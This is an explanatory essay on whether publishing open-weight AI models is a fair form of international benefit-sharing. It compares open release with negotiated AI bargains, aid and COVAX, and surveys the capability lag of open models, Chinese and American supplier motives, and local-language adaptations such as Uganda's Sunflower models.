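# Open-weight AI release as a form of international benefit-sharing

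## What are open-weight release, AI benefit-sharing and an AI bargain?

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, and most other countries get their AI from abroad. Some governments, companies and researchers therefore treat open-weight release as a form of international benefit-sharing, a way to get AI's gains to countries that cannot build such models. Their critics want supplier states, the states whose companies develop leading models, to hold back the strongest models and offer them under an agreement in which recipient states accept safety duties in return.

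Suppose the health ministry of a low-income country wants a system that summarises patient records and drafts advice for nurses in rural clinics. It could download a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without asking anyone's permission. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his weblog, lists it at 167 gigabytes on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, which would take just under four hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. Or the ministry could negotiate for a stronger, unpublished model. A supplier state might offer one cheaply, with engineers to install it, on condition that the ministry screens its users, reports incidents and lets inspectors in. The ministry would presumably like both. Much of the dispute is about whether it can have both, because a state that already has a decent model has less reason to accept conditions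 for a better one.

### Weights, and what their holder can do

A language model is a very large mathematical function. The computer turns a text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

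Running a finished model is far cheaper, though not free. The computer normally has to keep all the weights in fast memory, and 167 gigabytes is several times what a good consumer graphics card holds, so the ministry would need a server. Some open models are much bigger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), while the DeepSeek model has 304 billion. At the same number of bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill about 1.5 terabytes. Small models have also become surprisingly good. Willison noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored one point below the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index. A ministry with a single modest machine could try a small model, though one index is thin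 evidence for clinical work.

Whoever holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as clinic notes in a local language. This produces a new set of weights that the ministry can keep, copy and pass to its provinces.

With hosted access, by contrast, the model stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud company, and the user sends text through an application or a programming interface (API) and receives a reply. Patient records then leave the ministry's own machines, which is why *AI openness*, a commentary from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists healthcare among the sectors where local use of open-weight models is attractive. Cloud companies also host open-weight models, so a ministry without a server could rent access to the same DeepSeek model it might have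 downloaded.

The phrase "open-source AI" causes much confusion. An open-weight release publishes a model's finished weights. A fully open-source release also provides the code and enough information about the training data to rebuild the model, under a licence that lets others use, change and share it. The OECD describes openness as a spectrum, since developers can publish or withhold code, documentation and data separately, and licences vary. By its count, more than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build applications) commercially available in 2025 were open-weight.

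Publication is also permanent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a company hosting its own model can monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. After a release, it can do none of this for the copies that others hold, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Because the ministry holds its own copy of the weights, it can adapt the model, and the developer can't control what it does with that copy.

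### Benefit-sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as any effort that helps people in other countries to obtain the economic and wider social gains from AI, or to obtain them sooner. The paper was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The case for benefit-sharing starts from unequal use of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remains below 10%.

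According to Dennis and colleagues, people who call for benefit-sharing have at least one of three motives. Some want faster growth and development in low- and middle-income countries, which the World Bank classified as those with a yearly national income of $14,005 per person or less in 2023. Others want technological self-determination. A country that depends entirely on foreign systems has little influence over how companies develop them, so these advocates want more countries to be able to build and shape their own AI. The third motive is geopolitical. A supplier state may share AI to win partners, gain markets ahead of a rival, or draw other states into common safety rules.

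These motives can conflict. In a post summarising the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that some arrangements could leave recipients dependent on a supplier that then uses the dependence to influence them. A foreign ministry in the supplier state might want that outcome, while an advocate of self-determination would consider it a failure of the policy.

The routes by which benefits could reach a country also number three, each with its own difficulty.

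| Route | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources | Computing power, data, technical training, knowledge of how to train models | Spreads the means of building powerful systems with military as well as civilian uses |
| Sharing access | Applications, APIs, lower prices in poorer regions, open models | Someone has to prevent malicious use |
| Sharing proceeds | A portion of company profits or tax revenue, a global fund that holds shares in AI companies | Hard to set up, and may give recipients no part in developing AI |

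Dennis and colleagues classify open models as a form of access, alongside applications and APIs. This is reasonable but slightly awkward, because a nurse using an application and a ministry holding the weights both have "access", yet only the ministry can alter the model, run it offline, or train a local team on its inner workings. In those respects, a release resembles a gift of resources, which is why it appeals to people motivated by self-determination. It only partly fits the geopolitical motive. A release may well win a supplier friends and users, but Dennis and colleagues also describe benefit-sharing as an incentive, with access tied to compliance with safety protocols, and a supplier cannot impose that condition on weights that are already public.

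The definition does not require generosity, so a company that publishes weights to gain customers may still be sharing benefits. Clare and colleagues themselves raise a harder objection, that deliberate benefit-sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. They note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. But downloads are a poor measure of benefit, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and a download for an abandoned experiment counts the same as one for a working clinic system.

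### An AI bargain

The usual model for an AI bargain is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, Article IV of the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits states to help where they can. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In an AI bargain, recipient states would similarly accept limits or safety duties, and supplier states would provide access to models, computing power or money. Such AI help, given to a state under agreed terms, is a negotiated transfer. Negotiated transfers also happen without a bargain, as when a government finances the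 export of its own companies' systems purely for trade.

The comparison is loose in one important respect. Enriched uranium is scarce, and recipients who use it up have to ask for more. Weights cost almost nothing to copy and do not wear out, so a supplier that wants to be able to withhold something later has to keep the weights and offer hosted access, or offer things that do run out, such as chips and staff time.

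### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a bargain could offer the health ministry depends on how much better the closed model is than the free one. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the number of months since closed models first matched the capability of today's best open model.

The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in the period, it compared the best open model with earlier closed ones and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Significance matters when scores are close. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier,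 scores 153.5. Both scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the runs. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Six months seems the better figure for a buyer who wants an open model at least as good as the closed one, and four for someone asking when the difference stops being measurable.

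*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to a government that is reluctant to run a Chinese model. Raschka used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, so his figure does not show that the gap has narrowed since Epoch's measurement. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

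Government testers have tended to find larger gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

On cyber tasks, AISI reported that two Chinese open models lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It tested them on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. One of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and on the 32-step attack it got as far as one released almost seven months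 before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the leaders in cyber ability, so the 4-to-7-month range slightly understates its lag.

AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later results give that warning some support. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch, put GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind. The tests differ too much to establish that the gap is widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the general lag of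 Chinese models could reach nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips and American companies have made it harder to train rival models on their models' answers. This is a projection from press reports, and nobody has measured it yet.

All these figures probably understate how far open models trail the best closed model in existence. Epoch AI gives two reasons: open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and closed companies do not always release their strongest models. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that outside hosting companies may serve open models in a degraded form, which would make them look worse than they are. The unreleased models matter particularly here because a supplier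 state could offer one in a negotiation, and no published estimate of the lag includes them.

A lag in months also leaves out most of what the ministry needs to know, including the model's accuracy in the ministry's own languages, whether there is a server to run it on, and its price. Open models are often much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. How much the lag matters depends on the use. If a closed model from last spring could already summarise a patient record well enough, an open model that has since caught up with it will do the job, and being six months behind matters very little to the clinic. It matters more to a government team defending hospital networks against attackers who have the newest models.

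## Why might free release be fairer than a negotiated transfer?

Any health ministry in the world can download an open model immediately. A negotiated transfer takes longer because officials in the supplier state have to decide that the ministry qualifies, and then someone has to deliver what they promised. People who think free release is fairer mostly distrust those two steps, with some reason.

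The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls open weights "critical for enabling global majority participation in AI development", where the global majority is roughly the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its reasoning is that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a country without that money has to start from someone else's weights or go without. The report says that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but it doesn't make that claim for stronger ones.

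Access Now, a digital rights organisation, cares more about control than cost. In July, Giandana Gigena delivered its *Oral Statement* (2026) at a United Nations meeting on AI governance. He asked for "meaningful openness", balanced with safeguards, so that poorer countries could build their own technical capacity and stop depending on foreign expertise. In Access Now's October post, *Openness in AI development*, Gigena (2026) presents openness as a way to increase "people's agency over AI".

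Some advocates also have a commercial interest in open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list benefit-sharing and the diffusion of power among the four main benefits of open weights. Several of them work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) describes open models as shared infrastructure. It is by an employee of Reflection, which develops such models. These interests are a reason to check each premise of the argument separately, though they don't make it wrong.

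### The premises

A release reaches every state at once, so none has to wait its turn. A programmer in Lilongwe gets the same file on the same day as one in Zurich.

One state's use of open weights doesn't leave less for others, because the weights are cheap to copy. Economists call such goods non-rival. The servers that run the weights are rival, because when one ministry buys a server, another can't have it.

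When a model is released freely, no official or company decides who qualifies for access. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that open-source licences let developers use and modify a model "without having to ask permission". Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* examined US export controls that would have required licences for advanced model weights. It expected African governments to struggle with the controls because they had little capacity to enforce safeguards against chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and because the rules favoured partners whose supply chains did not depend on China, the leading exporter of AI technology to Africa. President Trump cancelled the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to *An Open Door*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an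 American think tank. The rule therefore never excluded anyone, but it shows how a reasonable-looking safety test could shut out the countries with the greatest need.

Free release also doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. Once a ministry has the model weights, a budget cut or a change of government in the supplier state doesn't affect its copy.

Finally, the recipient can adapt an openly released model, for instance to a minority language that a foreign company would not find profitable to support. Some closed providers also let customers fine-tune their models through an API, but the provider decides which changes to allow.

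All five premises concern what a state is free to do, not how much better off it will be. I'll discuss the size of the benefit after the comparison with promised help.

### The record of promised help

The oldest comparison is with foreign aid. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income. OECD (2026) reports that its group of donor governments gave 0.26% in 2025, or $174.3 billion, down from 0.34% the year before. Aid fell 23.1% in real terms, the largest one-year drop on record, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Meeting the UN target would have taken about $470 billion. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target.

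COVAX is a closer comparison, because it shared a new technology that rich countries already had. The World Health Organization and its partners set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the world and give free doses to 92 lower-income economies. Rich governments bought up the early supply, so COVAX came to rely on their donations. *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022) compares the pledges with UNICEF's delivery records, and *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* gives the figures for Africa.

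| Commitment | Target, forecast or pledge | Delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid as a share of donors' national income, 2025 | 0.7% | 0.26% | OECD |
| All COVAX doses, 2021 | 2 billion | 910 million | de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng |
| COVAX doses for African countries, first half of 2021 | 66 million | 18.2 million | *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* |
| US dose donations, by end of 2021 | Full pledge | 43% of pledge | de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng |
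| UK dose donations, by end of 2021 | Full pledge | 22% of pledge | de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng |

The doses that did arrive were often hard to use. More than half of the year's donations to COVAX came in the final six weeks, and the head of the World Health Organization said two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months of shelf life left. Some donors also reserved doses for countries of their choice, which undermined COVAX's formula for sharing them out.

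COVAX did much better in the end. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that managed its purchases, reported that COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies before it closed in December 2023, and estimated that these had averted 2.7 million deaths in lower-income economies (Gavi, 2023). Gavi was assessing its own programme, but even a much lower figure would be a large achievement. COVAX reached its 2021 target about two years late, however. Such a delay matters a great deal in a pandemic, and it would also matter for AI models because they go out of date quickly.

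The records of aid and vaccine donation are imperfect evidence against an AI bargain, because both were mostly gifts and donors who fell short lost little. In a bargain, the supplier state wants something back, and it might deliver more reliably if the recipient could stop cooperating. But poor countries have apparently had trouble collecting even when they had something to trade. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points to agreements under which countries provide genetic resources for research and should share in the results, but usually fail to get the benefits, including pandemic products.

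### Equal permission and equal ability

Suppose two countries, each with 20 million people, hold the same model weights. One has 1,000 suitable servers and the other has 100. If each server can draft 5,000 patient summaries a day, the first country can produce 5 million a day and the second 500,000, even though both have the same permission to use the model.

The difference matters more if the countries adapt the model. Fine-tuning it for local languages might occupy 80 servers for a month, which is 8% of the first country's capacity and 80% of the second's. But the second country will presumably use its summaries where they help most, so it may get more than a tenth of the first country's benefit.

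Whether the release was fair depends on the comparison one makes. If neither country had a usable model before, both have gained, the poorer one by 500,000 summaries a day, but the gap between them has grown from zero to 4.5 million. Someone who mainly wants to help the worst off should welcome the release, at least if no better offer was available, while someone who objects to the gap itself has a reason to hesitate. A supplier could close the gap by providing the other 4.5 million summaries through hosted access, but nine-tenths of the poorer country's service would then run on foreign computers.

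In their discussion of misuse, Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The same barrier must mean that these models mainly benefit well-resourced users.

*Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of scientists' habits, gives some support to this worry. It found that researchers in the Global South were not behind in using AI models. But among their papers that engaged with such models, the share relying only on APIs rose from 0.4% to 10%, the highest of any group. Grants of hardware or supercomputer time were associated with using and building on open models, while cloud credits from companies were associated with closed ones. These links may not be causal, since scientists who already preferred open models may have applied for the hardware. Still,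 free weights were evidently not enough to make everyone choose open models.

### Five criteria of fairness

Free release does best on reach, the number of countries that get anything. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a surge in contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America on the code-sharing site GitHub, which GitHub linked indirectly to open AI tools. The paper concedes that evidence of economic benefit is limited, so the surge is better evidence of participation than of economic gain. Negotiated sharing can also reach many countries, but more slowly. COVAX reached 146 economies, but at the end of 2021, 8.5% of people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with more than three-quarters in richer ones.

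Adequacy to need is a harder criterion for a release to meet. A developer chooses a model's size, languages and skills for its own purposes, which are unlikely to include serving a clinic in rural Malawi. The right to adapt the model helps if someone has the staff and machines to do so. A negotiated transfer can include engineers, servers and training, so it can meet the need much better, although donors also send what suits them, as they did with the nearly expired vaccines.

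If fairness means priority for the worst off, targeted sharing has the stronger claim. By Gavi's count, 1.76 billion of the 1.97 billion COVAX doses delivered by October 2023 went to lower-income economies. An open release gives Malawi no priority over Switzerland, which has more servers to run the model on. But donors do not reliably favour the poorest either. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) shows that donor governments and the European Union's institutions gave Ukraine $44.9 billion in 2025, and all the least developed countries together $28.1 billion. Donors may have had good reasons for this allocation other than priority for the poorest.

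Having access to a model is separate from having a voice in decisions about it, as the title of *Voice and Access in AI* suggests. A release gives the ministry control over its own copy but no say in how the developer trains the model, which data it uses or which behaviour it rewards. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that openness adopted in the name of including Africa can threaten communities' agency and ownership. COVAX also gave recipients little say. Gorodensky, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*, found that recipient countries had an advisory group while Gavi's board held ultimate responsibility, and that the public had little information about the algorithm used to allocate doses. A state negotiating for itself might get more say, particularly if the supplier badly wants an agreement.

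A downloaded model is likely to last longer than a negotiated transfer, though it will become outdated. Donors can cut aid quickly. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that direct health aid to Malawi, where outside money pays for about 60% of health spending, will fall by 50.8% between 2024 and 2026. A model on the health ministry's server would still be available after that cut, but the clinics meant to use it might close.

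### What each side can answer

Defenders of release can fairly object to comparing real open models with an ideal agreement. No one has offered the ministry a tailored system with engineers and servers, and after COVAX it might reasonably expect any such offer to deliver only half of what it promised. It can use the free model while it waits. If rich governments want to help the poorest countries more than others, they can pay for servers and training to go with open weights, and the release will have made that help cheaper.

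The strongest objection is that free release still depends on a gatekeeper. *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in India's Hindustan Times, praises open weights for letting countries build without "renting from a foreign gatekeeper". Yet before publication, one company decides which model to release, when, and whether to keep a better one for paying customers. No recipient state takes part in that decision, and nobody owes a ministry a successor to the model it has downloaded. Critics could cite Britain's vaccine pledge when it delivered 22% of the doses it had promised, but a ministry will have no pledge to cite if a developer stops publishing its models.

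## Who offers open models to poorer countries, and for what reasons?

Developers have no obligation to keep releasing open models, so it helps governments that use them to know why developers release them. Private Chinese companies release most of the leading open models, and China's government has made those releases part of its diplomacy. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has also offered open-weight models to foreign governments. India and France have proposed an approach that would not depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

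### China's offer

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, calling for cooperation with and assistance to developing countries to narrow the gaps in AI and in the capacity to govern it. Cheung and Wang (2026) quote this call in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation that follows Chinese policy. The promise was vague because it did not commit anyone to a specific amount of assistance.

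China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries among the signatories. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation on AI and its governance, according to the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

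Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, say the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will help members build AI skills through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that have something to offer with countries that need it, encourage members to build an open-source ecosystem together, and support the United Nations in governing AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards to the list. Sun and Zhou also report that members stay free to work with anyone else and that joining puts no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development, so WAICO doesn't seem to be offering help in exchange for limits on that development.

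President Xi Jinping made firmer promises at the World AI Conference the next day (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years and AI application centres with six groupings of states, including the African Union. He also pledged to give 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. If China divided the places equally among the 37 other members WAICO had by November, each would get about 27 a year, but the offer is open to developing countries in general. Xi urged the world to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", but did not promise that any Chinese company would publish a model or continue publishing them.

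Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago, and suggest that WAICO mainly provides access to models, whereas the bank provided finance. This seems to give WAICO too much credit, since Malawi's health ministry could already download any model that a Chinese company had published, even though Malawi was not among the 29 original signatories. Membership might get the ministry a few useful training places.

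WAICO's members have their own reasons for joining. Dmitry Grigorenko, Russia's deputy prime minister, hoped it would help promote Russian AI in foreign markets, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Kazakhstan wanted to share expertise and narrow the technology gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

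Since the ceremony, the organisation has mainly gathered signatures and ratifications. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and at least one other had signed by November. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote him as still speaking of getting the organisation started. Russia's government also accepted the agreement in November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but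 it gives the same date for the Russian resolution accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia.

Xi said more about open models in September, at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. According to the Hindustan Times report *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics*, he promised that China would "be a pioneer in establishing a Brics AI open source community", support joint work on language models and hold training courses. He also proposed a BRICS cloud platform. An editorial in the same newspaper credited him with proposing pooled computing power and shared foundation models, which is more specific than the wording in its news report.

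BRICS has not adopted the plan. The summit's declaration mentions neither the open-source community nor the cloud platform, and commits members only to cooperate more broadly on access to AI resources, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) dates the declaration to Saturday 12 September, and Xi announced the community the next day, so the omission is weak evidence that anyone refused it. The article takes the omission as a sign that India, the United Arab Emirates and others have not fully embraced China's vision, which may well be true. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and could bring the plan back.

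### Why China favours open weights

Justin Yifu Lin, a Peking University economist and former chief economist of the World Bank, argues for open weights as development policy. Much of the Global South missed out on the first three industrial revolutions, but Lin thinks it could do better in this one because open models make advanced technology cheap to obtain and adapt. He also thinks countries that enter a new industry late have an advantage because they have no old systems to replace. But in his interview with a Chinese official outlet, published as *open-weight AI could give the Global South a second chance* (Zhao, 2026), Lin added that each country has to find the right uses "by itself" and needs local talent to turn models into working applications. His argument therefore supports paying to train people as well as publishing weights.

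Cheung and Wang put more weight on China's own needs, beginning with its shortage of computing power. They report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, a gap that left it two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, developers elsewhere improve and adapt the model on their own machines, which makes up for some of the shortage. Publishing the weights presumably also helps because foreign users can run the model without using Chinese servers.

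Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Much of the world's AI software depends on CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, so customers find it hard to switch to another maker. A chipmaker that has a model's weights can tune its own hardware and software to run that model well. Liang believes that Chinese products are quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage, although it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could give Huawei its weights privately, so this only partly explains why it publishes them. But publication lets every chipmaker start work without a contract, and foreign users who like the model might later consider the chips.

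Of the motives for releasing open models, winning trust in foreign markets best fits what recipients want. In an interview cited by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said the company kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Publishing a model made a company famous, he said, and some users then paid for its API or other services. A Chinese company that wanted American customers also had little choice but to publish its weights, because "people just don't accept your API". A health ministry may have the same worry about sending patient records to China. If Z.ai publishes the weights, the ministry can run the model on its own server and keep the records there, and Z.ai gains a user it would otherwise have lost.

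Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, two Chinese legal scholars, expect open models to bring China influence as well as users. In a June 2026 article quoted by Cheung and Wang, they argue that countries that adopt strong open models as a "digital public good" will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call this "using technology to carry rules" and think it will last longer and persuade more people than exporting rules alone.

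An open-weight model can carry rules with it, partly because training has already settled what the model refuses to discuss and how it treats disputed subjects. A ministry's engineers also learn the tools that go with one family of models, which gives the ministry a reason to back technical standards that suit those tools. WAICO would be a convenient place to do so because its task is to harmonise standards.

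Zhang and Xu's claim about laws is, for now, a prediction. Downloading Qwen doesn't oblige a government to regulate AI as China does. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that the Japanese company Rakuten based a model on DeepSeek V3 that Japan's government helped fund, and that Singapore's flagship model is based on Qwen. Neither country signed the WAICO agreement that July. A poorer country with fewer alternatives might be easier to influence, but Cheung and Wang give no example of one that adopted Chinese rules because it used Chinese weights.

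### OpenAI's offer, and a third approach

OpenAI makes a similar argument to Zhang and Xu's, but for American models. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published when the company released open-weight models on 5 August 2025, announced that OpenAI would offer them to governments through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping allies and partners build AI infrastructure. It said that governments could run the models on their own computers where data must not leave the country, and that open weights would lower barriers for emerging markets. It also described AI models as "a form of soft power" and argued that the country with the most widely used models shapes the standards others follow.

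OpenAI hoped its release would give "swing states", presumably countries that could choose either American or Chinese suppliers, an incentive to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". But these governments don't have to choose one side. They can download models from both OpenAI and DeepSeek, test them on their own records and keep both. Autocratic governments can download them too. OpenAI can be selective only about what it offers alongside the weights, such as help with building infrastructure.

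India and France have proposed AI that is based on democratic values and gives countries autonomy from the big technology powers, according to the Hindustan Times editorial. They would collaborate on open-access infrastructure and privacy-protecting data sharing. The editorial argues for this over a BRICS project under Chinese leadership, because China requires models within its jurisdiction to align with state objectives and applies its surveillance rules to them.

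Surveillance is a good reason for caution with a Chinese-led cloud platform, but it is much less of a concern when a ministry runs the weights on its own server. The worry about state objectives applies in both cases because training has already shaped the model's answers, though fine-tuning can change some of them. The India–France approach, at least as the editorial describes it, has neither a model nor a budget, so it is little use to a ministry that needs a system this year. The Indian Express notes that India is separately spending public money on computing infrastructure and Indian models through its IndiaAI Mission. Other countries may eventually be able to download those models.

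### What self-interest changes

A supplier's motive doesn't determine how much a recipient gains. If GLM-5.3 drafts good advice for nurses in Malawi, they benefit just as much whether Z.ai released the model to help Malawi, sell API access or antagonize the US government.

Self-interest, however, gives both OpenAI and Chinese officials reason to exaggerate what a release does for poor countries, so the ministry should rely on its own tests. It also affects which abilities a developer works on. Cheung and Wang report that Kimi K3 beat every rival on a leaderboard for frontend coding, the programming of what users see on a website. That focus makes sense for a company that wants programmers to notice it, and any help to a rural clinic is a by-product. If Zhang and Xu are right about rules, a recipient may also lose some freedom over its own standards, and it would have to weigh that loss against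 the gains from the model.

Motives matter most for future supply because they can change quickly. Zhipu moved from closed to open models within about a year, which benefited recipients. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who cared more about API revenue. If Chinese companies get more chips, they will be able to serve more foreign customers themselves, and the managers' case will look stronger. The Chinese government is also discussing limits on publishing the strongest models.

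Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution which can spread a resource "can also meter it". China can't limit access to weights that ministries already hold, but it could ration the training places and the proposed cloud platform, and tell its companies to stop publishing weights.

Even so, a self-interested supplier may be more dependable than a generous one. Rich governments cut their aid by almost a quarter in 2025 and lost little by it. A Chinese company that stopped publishing its models would lose the foreign users who won't accept its API, and while American and Chinese suppliers compete for the same countries, neither side will want to leave open models to the other. These incentives make it reasonable to expect more free models over the next year or two, but they are a poor basis for a ten-year health programme unless the ministry could keep it going with the last model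 it downloaded.

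## What have poorer countries built on open models, and what else did they need?

Leading open models are trained mostly on English, Chinese and a few other languages with a lot of text online. Small teams in Uganda, Nigeria, Kenya and Singapore have retrained open models for the languages of their regions, sometimes with very little computing power. Few of the results have become public services, though, and the best trial of such a service took place before the service used a large language model.

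### Adapting a model to a new language

Akera, Ouma and colleagues at Sunbird AI built Uganda's Sunflower models by adapting the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 to about 40 Ugandan languages (*Sunflower*, 2025).

They began by looking for text. Some was online, including news articles and Bible translations in 28 languages, although a few of these used archaic forms. The team also scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, and transcribed over 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, Simba FM. For some languages with little text, they used a separate model to translate more from English. They collected about 1 billion characters and cut this to 0.75 billion by removing duplicates and clutter.

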